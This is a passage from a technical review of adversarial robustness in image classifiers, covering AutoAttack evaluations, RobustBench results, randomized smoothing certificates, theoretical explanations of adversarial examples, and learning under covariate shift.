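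The two gradient attacks differ in their loss. One uses the ordinary training loss, which depends on the scale of the network's logits. If the highest logits are 8, 3 and 1, multiplying all the logits by 1,000 changes no prediction, but the top probability becomes so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stalls. For the other attack, Croce and Hein therefore used a loss that divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, then negates the result. If the class with logit 8 is correct, the loss is −(8 − 3)/(8 − 1), or about −0.71, at either scale.

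Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since a fixed set of attacks can still miss errors that an adaptive attack would find.

### The leading results

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) introduced the leading CIFAR-10 network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks first. The table also lists the leaders on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of images the same size as CIFAR-10's, and on ImageNet, where the usual perturbation budget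 is 4/255.

| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leading model | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leading model | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which analysed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found no model newer than 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure, 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget, for a model that Bunzel does not list.

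The figure for Mądry and colleagues has fallen only from 45.8% to about 44% after years of stronger attacks, which is good evidence that adversarial training removes errors instead of hiding them. Some newer entries have held up less well. MeanSparse, applied to the network from Bartoldson and colleagues, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. A defence that keeps only the most active units in each layer fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leading ImageNet model also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% may be slightly too high.

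### Guarantees from random noise

An attack can only ever give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound, by proving that no change within some radius can alter the prediction. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top class has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up has probability pB, the answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

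R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28. R is half of σ times the difference between them, 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand for a network whose two classes meet at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the image must be 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker who moves the image that far towards the boundary reduces the share to 50%, and any further movement changes the answer. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case, so for any other network with the same starting share, a shift of the same length cannot reduce the share further.

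For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.64 covers every change of up to about 3 brightness steps per colour value. Covering the usual limit of 8 steps requires a radius of 1.74. At σ = 0.5, the network must then give the same answer on about 99.975% of the noisy copies. More noise increases the radius for a given pA but makes the image harder to recognise, so pA tends to fall. The program must estimate the probabilities from thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, not certainty.

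Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified methods were not yet competitive with adversarial training against large perturbations. RobustBench includes one network that was trained to make a different kind of proof work. The proof guarantees that the network classifies 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under any allowed perturbation, and the best attack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so the true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, the network's accuracy on unperturbed images is only 44.73%.

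### Costs in accuracy, data and compute

Robust models usually do worse on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. For the models whose exact design had a published score under ordinary training, clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures may understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra training data. The loss has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, although better network designs account for part of the increase.

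Adversarial training may lower clean accuracy by discarding patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily reverse. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tried to preserve some of these patterns. During training, their attack cannot change the pixels that matter most for recognising the object, which a person or another network marks in advance. They report higher clean accuracy, with robust accuracy maintained or improved, especially against attacks limited to small changes. This result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because protecting those pixels also weakens the training attack, and a weaker attack would be expected to reduce clean accuracy less anyway.

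Bartoldson and colleagues trained their network on 300 million images made by a generative model, in addition to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. An ordinary network learns the same task well from the original images alone. Adversarial training also takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training, according to estimates cited by Wang and colleagues. To train a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images, they began with small images and a one-step attack, then finished with a much shorter phase that used full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller model, halving the width and height of the images in the long first phase cut that phase's computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points.

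### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with different amounts of data and compute and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from both. The curves rise slowly and level off near 90%, and they concluded that scaling alone could not practically raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 far beyond their result of about 74%. They then ran a small study in which people classified the altered images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer showed the original class.

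This means that some altered images at 8/255 no longer deserve the label copied from the original, which affects how we read the leaderboard. If people would reach about 90%, wrong labels may account for roughly 10 of the 26 points the leading network loses, and about 16 are errors people would not make. This split is rough because the curves extend beyond any network the researchers trained and the study with people was small. It also applies only to attacks on a robust network, because changes that fool an ordinary network are usually much less visible.

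### The dispute over a multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that takes less computation than adversarial training. Their classifier takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from many layers of one network, so an attacker has to change most of those predictions at once. They reported about 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, higher than the leading RobustBench score. Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues replied in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that the noise and the way of combining predictions hid the gradient, as in the defences of 2018. They reported that an adaptive attack reduced robust accuracy to nearly zero.

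In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) identified a mistake in the attack's code. The attack ran in rounds, and each round limited the change relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change could therefore grow by about 8 brightness steps per round and reach 160 over 20 rounds, or 20 times the budget. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error. With a corrected attack on a stronger version of the classifier, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100.

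Fort also argued that some successful attacks within the budget had changed what people saw in the images. At a lecture, Fort showed an altered image of a house that the classifier labeled a road and an altered image of the sea that it labeled a mountain, and the audience mostly agreed with the classifier. This is weak evidence, since Fort chose the two images and gave the audience only a few classes to pick from, but it is consistent with the study by Bartoldson and colleagues.

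The mistake invalidates the near-zero figure but not the argument about hidden gradients. If the true figure is in the twenties, the original evaluation greatly overstated robustness, and the classifier is much less robust than the best adversarially trained network. But an ordinary network scores about 0% at this budget, so even 20% would be a real gain for a method that needs no adversarial training. That figure would still be an upper bound, since more attacks could lower it.

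### What partial success implies about the cause

On RobustBench, the WideResNet-28-10 network design has a robust accuracy of 0% after ordinary training and 67.73% after adversarial training with 20 million synthetic images. Most of these errors can therefore be avoided without changing the design. Daniely and Mehalel proved that untrained networks are also vulnerable to small changes, so ordinary training may fail to remove this weakness rather than create it.

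The success of adversarial training does not show why ordinary networks fail on altered images. The method penalises errors on the same kind of altered image that the test uses, so it would help whatever the cause. Its need for extra data fits the idea that a network must learn each class in more detail to resist attack, which takes more examples. Its lower accuracy on unaltered images fits the idea that ordinary networks rely on predictive patterns that an attacker can reverse. Both explanations may be true, and experiments on defences alone cannot separate them.

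The remaining errors do not show that the problem is incurable, because the current record reflects particular methods and computing budgets. A better test is whether a network also resists changes it was not trained on. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues dropped sharply once the changes were slightly larger than the limit used in training. Wang and colleagues found wider benefits at large scale. Their model was trained only on L-infinity changes, but it beat the best earlier models of that kind by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks, where L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. However, Salvatore and colleagues found that the most robust networks still confidently assign classes to vast numbers of images in which people would not see those classes.

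## Mathematical results on why small changes suffice

Unlike experiments on defences, a theorem can prove that a particular condition is enough to produce adversarial examples. The condition may concern the geometry of high-dimensional space, the data, the network's design or the training algorithm. But each proof holds only under simplifying assumptions, so how well it explains adversarial examples in practice depends on how well real images and networks meet those assumptions.

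### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as "Adversarial Spheres"), studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. An attacker who moves a point along its own sphere changes neither its correct label nor its probability.

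A network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It used ReLU units, the most common kind, which output max(0, z) for an input z. The network made no errors on 20 million test points, but an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

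Gilmer and colleagues then proved that any classifier with an error rate of μ on the inner sphere, where μ is at most one half, has errors near most points. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most on the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations of a bell curve. For a fixed error rate, the distance therefore shrinks as 1/√n.

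In the proof, the errors lie as far as possible from all other points when they form a cap around one pole. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045, and nearly all points lie close to the equator relative to any pole. A cap that holds 1% of the points must therefore start just 2.33 × 0.045, or about 0.10, above the equator. Reducing the error rate to one in 10 million moves the edge of the cap only to 0.23. On this task, the only way to push errors farther away is to make far fewer of them. Three quite different network designs came close to the theoretical limit.

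The geometry of this task amplifies a network's errors but does not cause them. A simpler network, whose boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid, can solve the task perfectly, and did so when trained on an unlimited supply of points. When it was trained on a million points, 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 coefficients fell outside the range needed for a perfect solution. Its estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰, because the errors in the coefficients cancel out at a random point. An attacker can still cause a misclassification by moving a point towards a single badly fitted axis, where the errors do not cancel out.

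Photographs and digits are not spread evenly over a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images, yet the average distance from an image to the nearest error is 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, that distance was 1.3. The geometry of the data therefore does not rule out a network of similar accuracy that is about five times as robust.

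### Classes that fill the cube

The sphere theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers even perfect classifiers. They treat images as points in a cube with n dimensions, where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the probability density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of a uniform distribution over the cube, and that the classifier assigns the class to at most half the cube. A random image from the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

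1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) give this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correcting a misprint in the original.

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, which gives the minimum amount a set must grow when every point within a distance ε is added to it. The points the classifier does not assign to the class fill at least half the cube. In high dimensions, expanding such a set slightly makes it fill almost the whole cube. Only images outside the expanded set are safe, and the probability that an image from the class falls there is at most U times the tiny remaining volume.

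Suppose ten equally large classes fill the cube without overlapping, so that U is 10. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, an L2 distance of 2 is a typical change of about 9 brightness steps per value. By the theorem, fewer than three images in a million are safe at that distance. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, however, the formula gives a probability below zero, which provides no information. The same is true at the L-infinity budget of 8/255, even when U is 1.

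U can also be enormous. If a class used only the darker half of the range for each of the 3,072 values, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², a number with 925 digits.

### The reply from human vision

People classify natural images well despite small changes, which seems to contradict a claim that adversarial examples are inevitable. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out which assumption has to fail. They proved that if any classifier has an error rate of at most δ under L2 changes of size ε, then at least one class must have 1 − δ of its probability inside a region with a volume of at most

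C · exp(−nε)

where C depends on the classifier. So if people are robust, the images of at least one class cannot be spread thinly through the space, and U must grow exponentially with n.

An image is safe from changes of size less than ε only if it lies at least ε inside the region assigned to its class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface, so the safe images must fit into a very small part of it. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume.

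Confining each class to a small region doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could share the same region. Pal and colleagues therefore proved in a second theorem that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy small regions with enough space between them. The theorem doesn't show how to learn that classifier from data.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the first condition on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and images from AI generators. They fitted a box around each class and wrote its volume as exp(−λn). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. These values are probably too high, and the boxes too small, because the researchers made at least 30,000 images per class by rotating, cropping and otherwise altering a few hundred originals. But the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers changes of the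 size that fooled the networks in this study only if λ is below about 0.0003, so it would not apply even if the estimates were much too high.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, started from a classifier's errors, as Gilmer and colleagues had on MNIST. They searched CIFAR-10 for a set that covers 5% of the images and grows as little as possible when every point within 8/255 of it is added. The best set they found grew to only 6.3%. The spread of the images would therefore allow a classifier with 5% error to reach about 93.7% robust accuracy, whereas the leading network on RobustBench has 73.71%. The earlier method of *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had estimated the achievable robust accuracy at about 82%.

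The higher figure may still be too optimistic. The search placed the errors without considering the labels, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that this misstates the realistic limit. Prescott and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be no training method that can learn such a classifier. Their result still shows that the spread of the data alone cannot explain most of current networks' vulnerability.

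### Why larger images are easier to attack

Networks become easier to fool as images get larger, which is puzzling if geometry is not the main cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained networks on the same pictures at widths from 64 to 400 pixels. For one adversarially trained network on the seed images, the typical change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell from about 6.6 brightness steps per value to 1.2. The researchers leave open whether the data or the networks cause this effect.

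Shafahi and colleagues had already enlarged MNIST digits without changing their content by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks trained on the enlarged digits were much easier to fool. Yet they proved that enlarging the images does not change the limit on how robust the best possible classifier can be, once the size of the attack is scaled to the size of the image. They concluded that the extra vulnerability came from training.

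A similar argument applies to photographs. A classifier for large images could average each block of pixels and pass the result to the best classifier for small images. Averaging cannot increase the typical change per pixel, so by this measure the combined classifier would be at least as robust as the small-image classifier. A robust classifier for small images therefore gives one for large images, but ordinary training apparently fails to find it.

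A network's vulnerability also depends on the content of the images. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10, which has 3,072. Networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. CIFAR-10 images are more varied, and their neighbouring pixels are less alike, so the classes probably occupy larger and more complicated regions.

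### Networks with random weights

In other theorems, adversarial examples follow from the network's design, with no assumption about the distribution of images. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, writes that this work began with random ReLU networks in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer. The first proof required each layer to be narrower than the one before, and later proofs removed this requirement. These proofs show that for an input x with n numbers, some change of size about ‖x‖/√n alters the output.

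Daniely extended the result to convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The proof uses the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights. The rotated weights are just as likely as the originals, so a fixed input in a random network behaves like a randomly rotated input in a fixed network. In the simplest case, half of these rotated inputs get a positive output and half get a negative one. An isoperimetric inequality for rotations then implies that almost every input is close to one whose output has the opposite sign.

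This argument shows that a nearby adversarial example exists but not how to find it. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step is enough to find one. Their proof uses three facts that hold with high probability. The network's output has absolute value at most some constant a, its gradient at the input has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. A step of that length along the gradient therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign.

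Their theorem requires a fixed number of layers and smooth units, which excludes ReLU. Like Daniely's theorem for ReLU networks, it also assumes that the number of values at each input position is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has only three values per pixel, so neither theorem strictly covers an ordinary image network.

A larger gap is that deployed networks are trained, and training could remove the initial weakness.

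### Training that prefers fragile solutions

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that ordinary training can miss a robust solution. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units:

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted class. Many settings of the parameters classify all the training examples correctly, and gradient descent favours some of them even though the loss does not ask for them. This preference is called implicit bias. With the usual losses, and in the limit of very small steps, training moves towards parameters that satisfy the conditions for an optimum of this problem:

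minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ stands for all the parameters and yᵢ is the correct label, 1 or −1. In effect, training searches for small parameters that still give each example an output with the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1.

Vardi and colleagues give an example in which small parameters lead to fragile predictions. The training set has 10,000 inputs in 10,000 dimensions, split evenly between two classes. Each input has the value 100 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. A robust network has one unit per example, with a negative constant bⱼ = −1 that keeps the unit off unless the input is close to its example. A training input must then move a distance of at least 50 before its predicted class changes.

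Removing the constants and halving the weights wⱼ gives a second network with smaller parameters and the same outputs on all the training inputs. But in this network, all the units for other examples are on the verge of switching on. A change of length 2.83 raises each of the 5,000 units for the opposite class by 0.0004. Together these increases lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1, much as many tiny effects add up in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues.

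The general theorem assumes that the training inputs have length √n, are nearly at right angles to each other, and are few relative to n. Under these conditions, a small change can fool the trained network on every training example, however wide the network is. The change is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, so it depends only on the data. The same pattern, added for one class and subtracted for the other, therefore works on every example and on every network of this kind trained on the same data. This offers an explanation for both universal perturbations and transfer.

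Real training sets break the theorem's assumptions because photographs of the same class resemble each other and often outnumber the dimensions. In experiments on random points, the same pattern still worked with many more examples than the theorem allows, and varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The theorem also covers only the training examples. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and co-authors addressed both similar inputs and new examples. They proved that when the data form clusters, training produces networks that classify new examples accurately but remain vulnerable to small changes, even though robust networks exist. Neither proof covers networks with many layers.

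### The cost in data, parameters and computation

Robustness may also require more resources than accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form clouds around the points θ and −θ in n dimensions. Each coordinate of θ has magnitude about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has standard deviation proportional to n^(1/4). A single labelled example is enough to build an accurate linear classifier, because the signal adds up over all the coordinates while much of the noise cancels.

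That classifier's weights, however, are mostly noise from its one training example. An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by about ε · n · n^(1/4), while the signal is only about n. Averaging m examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of √m, so resisting the attack takes roughly ε²√n examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, quadrupling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the number of examples needed for robustness, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

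This is consistent with the leading CIFAR-10 network's use of 300 million extra training images. But the amount of extra data needed depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a second model, where each coordinate takes one of two values, as pixels in MNIST almost do. They found that rounding the inputs in this model removes most of the need for extra data.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a cost in parameters. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest rate at which a network's output can change as its input moves. If a network with p parameters fits m noisy labels in n dimensions more closely than the noise justifies, then, up to constants and logarithms,

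L ≥ √(mn/p)

About m parameters can be enough to fit the labels of m training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about mn parameters, where n is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, so mn is about 150 million. A network that fits the labels with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant L of at least roughly 10.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the key assumption is isoperimetry, which makes the output of a smooth function almost constant over random inputs. The probability that one such function matches m noisy labels is therefore tiny, about exp(−mn/L²), where n is the number of input dimensions and L is the function's maximum steepness. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them can be expected to match the labels only if p is at least about mn/L².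 If real images vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, n should be replaced by a smaller number. A large L shows only that the function is steep somewhere, not necessarily near a typical image.

Even with enough data and parameters, finding a robust classifier may take too much computation. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task that a simple linear classifier solves accurately but not robustly. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine it. But they proved that no efficient algorithm can find it using only approximate averages over the data, which is how many standard methods learn. The robust cue lies along one unknown direction, and averages reveal almost nothing about which one. Nobody has shown that the robust cues in photographs are hidden this way, and the success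 of adversarial training suggests that many are easier to find.

### A cost in clean accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) describes data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability q and −y otherwise. The other n features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

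Let q be 95%, n be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03y, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

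No cleverer combination can avoid the trade-off. To exceed 95%, a classifier must trust the weak features when they contradict the strong one. Suppose the strong feature is 1 and the weak features point to −1. In clean data this occurs when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time for that label. Under attack, exactly the same inputs occur when the label is 1 and the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. Each correct answer in the first case is therefore a wrong answer in the second, which is 19 times as common. In general, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

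δ · q / (1 − q)

With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed 19%.

The trade-off disappears if the strong feature is always right. In photographs, an object's shape may come close to being such a feature, since people still recognise objects accurately after small changes to the image. Current robust networks could then be losing clean accuracy because that feature is hard to learn, rather than because of a limit set by the data.

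### Where the results conflict

The theorems place the cause in different parts of the problem and so imply different remedies.

| Result | Main cause | What could remove the nearby errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Geometry, given a few errors | An error rate very close to zero |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Geometry, given widely spread classes | Classes in small, separate regions |
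| Schmidt and colleagues | Data | More training examples |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Data | A reliable feature that an attacker cannot reverse |
| Daniely; Daniely and Mehalel | Architecture with random weights | Training that removes the initial weakness |
| Bubeck and Sellke | Architecture with too few parameters | A larger network |
| Vardi and colleagues | Training algorithm | A different training objective |
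| Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn | Training algorithm | A method that uses more than averages |

The results conflict most sharply on how robustness affects accuracy. On the spheres, a classifier can become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors, while in the model of Tsipras and colleagues it must make more. Both theorems are correct because they describe different data. A perfect rule for the spheres is also robust, whereas the best rule for the second model depends on features that an attacker can reverse. Experiments are needed to determine which model is closer to photographs.

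The results on network size are easier to reconcile. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth fit needs many parameters, while Vardi and colleagues find that extra width does not help. The robust network that the latter construct has one unit for each of the m training examples, and each unit has n weights. It therefore has about mn parameters, as Bubeck and Sellke's law requires. Ordinary training does not reach this solution, even when the network is large enough to represent it.

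Adversarial training can make a network more robust without changing its design, which favours explanations based on training and data over those based on geometry or architecture alone. However, the model of Tsipras and colleagues explains real networks only if the patterns those networks rely on resemble the model's weak features.

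## Mathematical results on learning under covariate shift

The theorems on adversarial examples concern the worst small change to an input. Under a natural shift, nobody searches for that change, and a learner may have unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. It can use these inputs to correct for some shifts, but only if the training data contain enough examples of the kinds of input that appear in deployment.

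### Importance weighting

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in training, q(x) their density in deployment, and ℓ(x) a model's average loss on input x. Under covariate shift, an input's label probabilities are the same in both settings, so ℓ(x) is the same too. The expected loss in deployment is therefore

E_q[ℓ] = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) · (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) dx = E_p[w(x) ℓ(x)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

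The middle step multiplies and divides by p(x), so p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. If we know w(x), we can fit a model to the deployment distribution by minimising the weighted loss on training examples.

In the earlier worked example, type A falls from 90% of inputs to 30% and type B rises from 10% to 70%, so the weights are 1/3 and 7. Among 1,000 training inputs, a network that errs on 2% of A and 30% of B makes about 18 errors on A and 30 on B. The weighted total is 6 + 210 = 216, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct deployment error rate of 21.6%.

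### When an unweighted fit is biased

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true relation between inputs and labels. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that for such a model, when the sample is large, the best weight for each training example is the ratio of the test density to the training density at its input. If some setting does give the true relation, equal weights are best.

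Tian (2024) proves in *Lecture 3* that an unweighted fit is harmless in that case. At any input x, the expected logarithmic loss of another setting θ exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their label probabilities, which is never negative. Since θ* is best at every input, it is also best on average over any distribution of inputs. Weighting would only make the estimate noisier.

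A misspecified model cannot fit every input, and the weights determine which inputs it fits best. Suppose the correct output is 0 for every A input and 10 for every B input, but the model can return only one number for all inputs. An unweighted least-squares fit returns the training average, 1, and has a mean squared error of 57 in deployment. The weighted fit returns the deployment average, 7, and has an error of 21. A model with a separate number for each type would learn 0 and 10 with or without weights.

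### Effective sample size and missing inputs

Large weights make an estimate depend on few examples. If all the losses are equally noisy, n weighted examples are as informative as

(Σw)² / Σw²

unweighted ones, a number known as the effective sample size. For the 900 A and 100 B examples, Σw is 1,000 and Σw² is 900/9 + 100 × 49 = 5,000, so the effective sample size is 200. If B made up only 1% of the training data, its weight would be 70 and the effective sample size about 20.

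Now suppose the deployment data is 30% A, 60% B and 10% a type C that never occurs in training. The weight for C is 0.1 divided by zero, which is undefined. The weighted errors on A and B still add up to 18.6%, but the true error rate could be anything from 18.6% to 28.6%, depending on the network's error rate on C. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes such gaps in coverage as typical of high-dimensional problems.

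A correctly specified model with few parameters may still predict correctly on C. For example, if the true function is a straight line, A and B may be enough to determine it everywhere. A large neural network can represent many functions that agree on A and B but differ on C, and the training loss alone cannot distinguish between them.

### A bound on the error in deployment

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the deployment error without using weights. For a task with two classes and any classifier h in a class H,

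ε_Q(h) ≤ ε_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

Here ε_P and ε_Q are the error rates in training and deployment. The divergence d measures how much the two input distributions differ in ways that matter to H:

d(P, Q) = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P(h ≠ h′) − Q(h ≠ h′)|

The divergence term is large if two classifiers in H agree on most training inputs but disagree on many deployment inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training and deployment error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both settings.

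The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h can err only where h* errs or where the two disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½d higher in deployment than in training. In training, they can disagree only where at least one errs. Adding these limits gives the bound.

The divergence d can be estimated from unlabelled inputs by training a second classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The fewer mistakes it makes, the larger the estimate. For a simpler version of d, which uses single classifiers instead of pairs, misclassifying 45% of each sample gives ½d = 0.1, while misclassifying 10% gives 0.8. Finding the best classifier is usually intractable, and a worse one underestimates the divergence. Estimating λ is harder still, because it requires labels from deployment.

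The bound can be very loose. In the worked example, B's share rises by 60 percentage points, so ½d is 0.6 if H contains two classifiers that disagree exactly on B. The bound on the first network's deployment error is then 64.8% plus λ, while its actual error is 21.6%. If a classifier can tell training photographs from deployment photographs perfectly, ½d can reach 1, which makes the bound at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

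Adversarial examples also produce a large divergence. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and the leading robust network with 93.68% can disagree on at most 11.5% of unaltered test images. Although their similar clean accuracies don't reveal it, they disagree on at least 73.7% of images altered to fool the ordinary network, because the robust network still classifies that many correctly. For any H that contains both networks, ½d is therefore at least 0.62.

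### Why covariate shift is a weak assumption

The bound holds without assuming covariate shift, but it is useful only if d and λ are both small. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that assuming covariate shift cannot make up for a large d or a large λ, whatever algorithm the learner uses and however many unlabelled deployment inputs it has.

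In one of their examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and deployment uses only the even-numbered ones. No point occurs in both, so covariate shift holds whatever labels the even points have. The divergence is also small if each classifier in H splits the line at a threshold, since every interval contains nearly equal shares of the odd and even points. Now suppose the even points are either all 0 or all 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and any prediction that is correct in one case is wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or higher.

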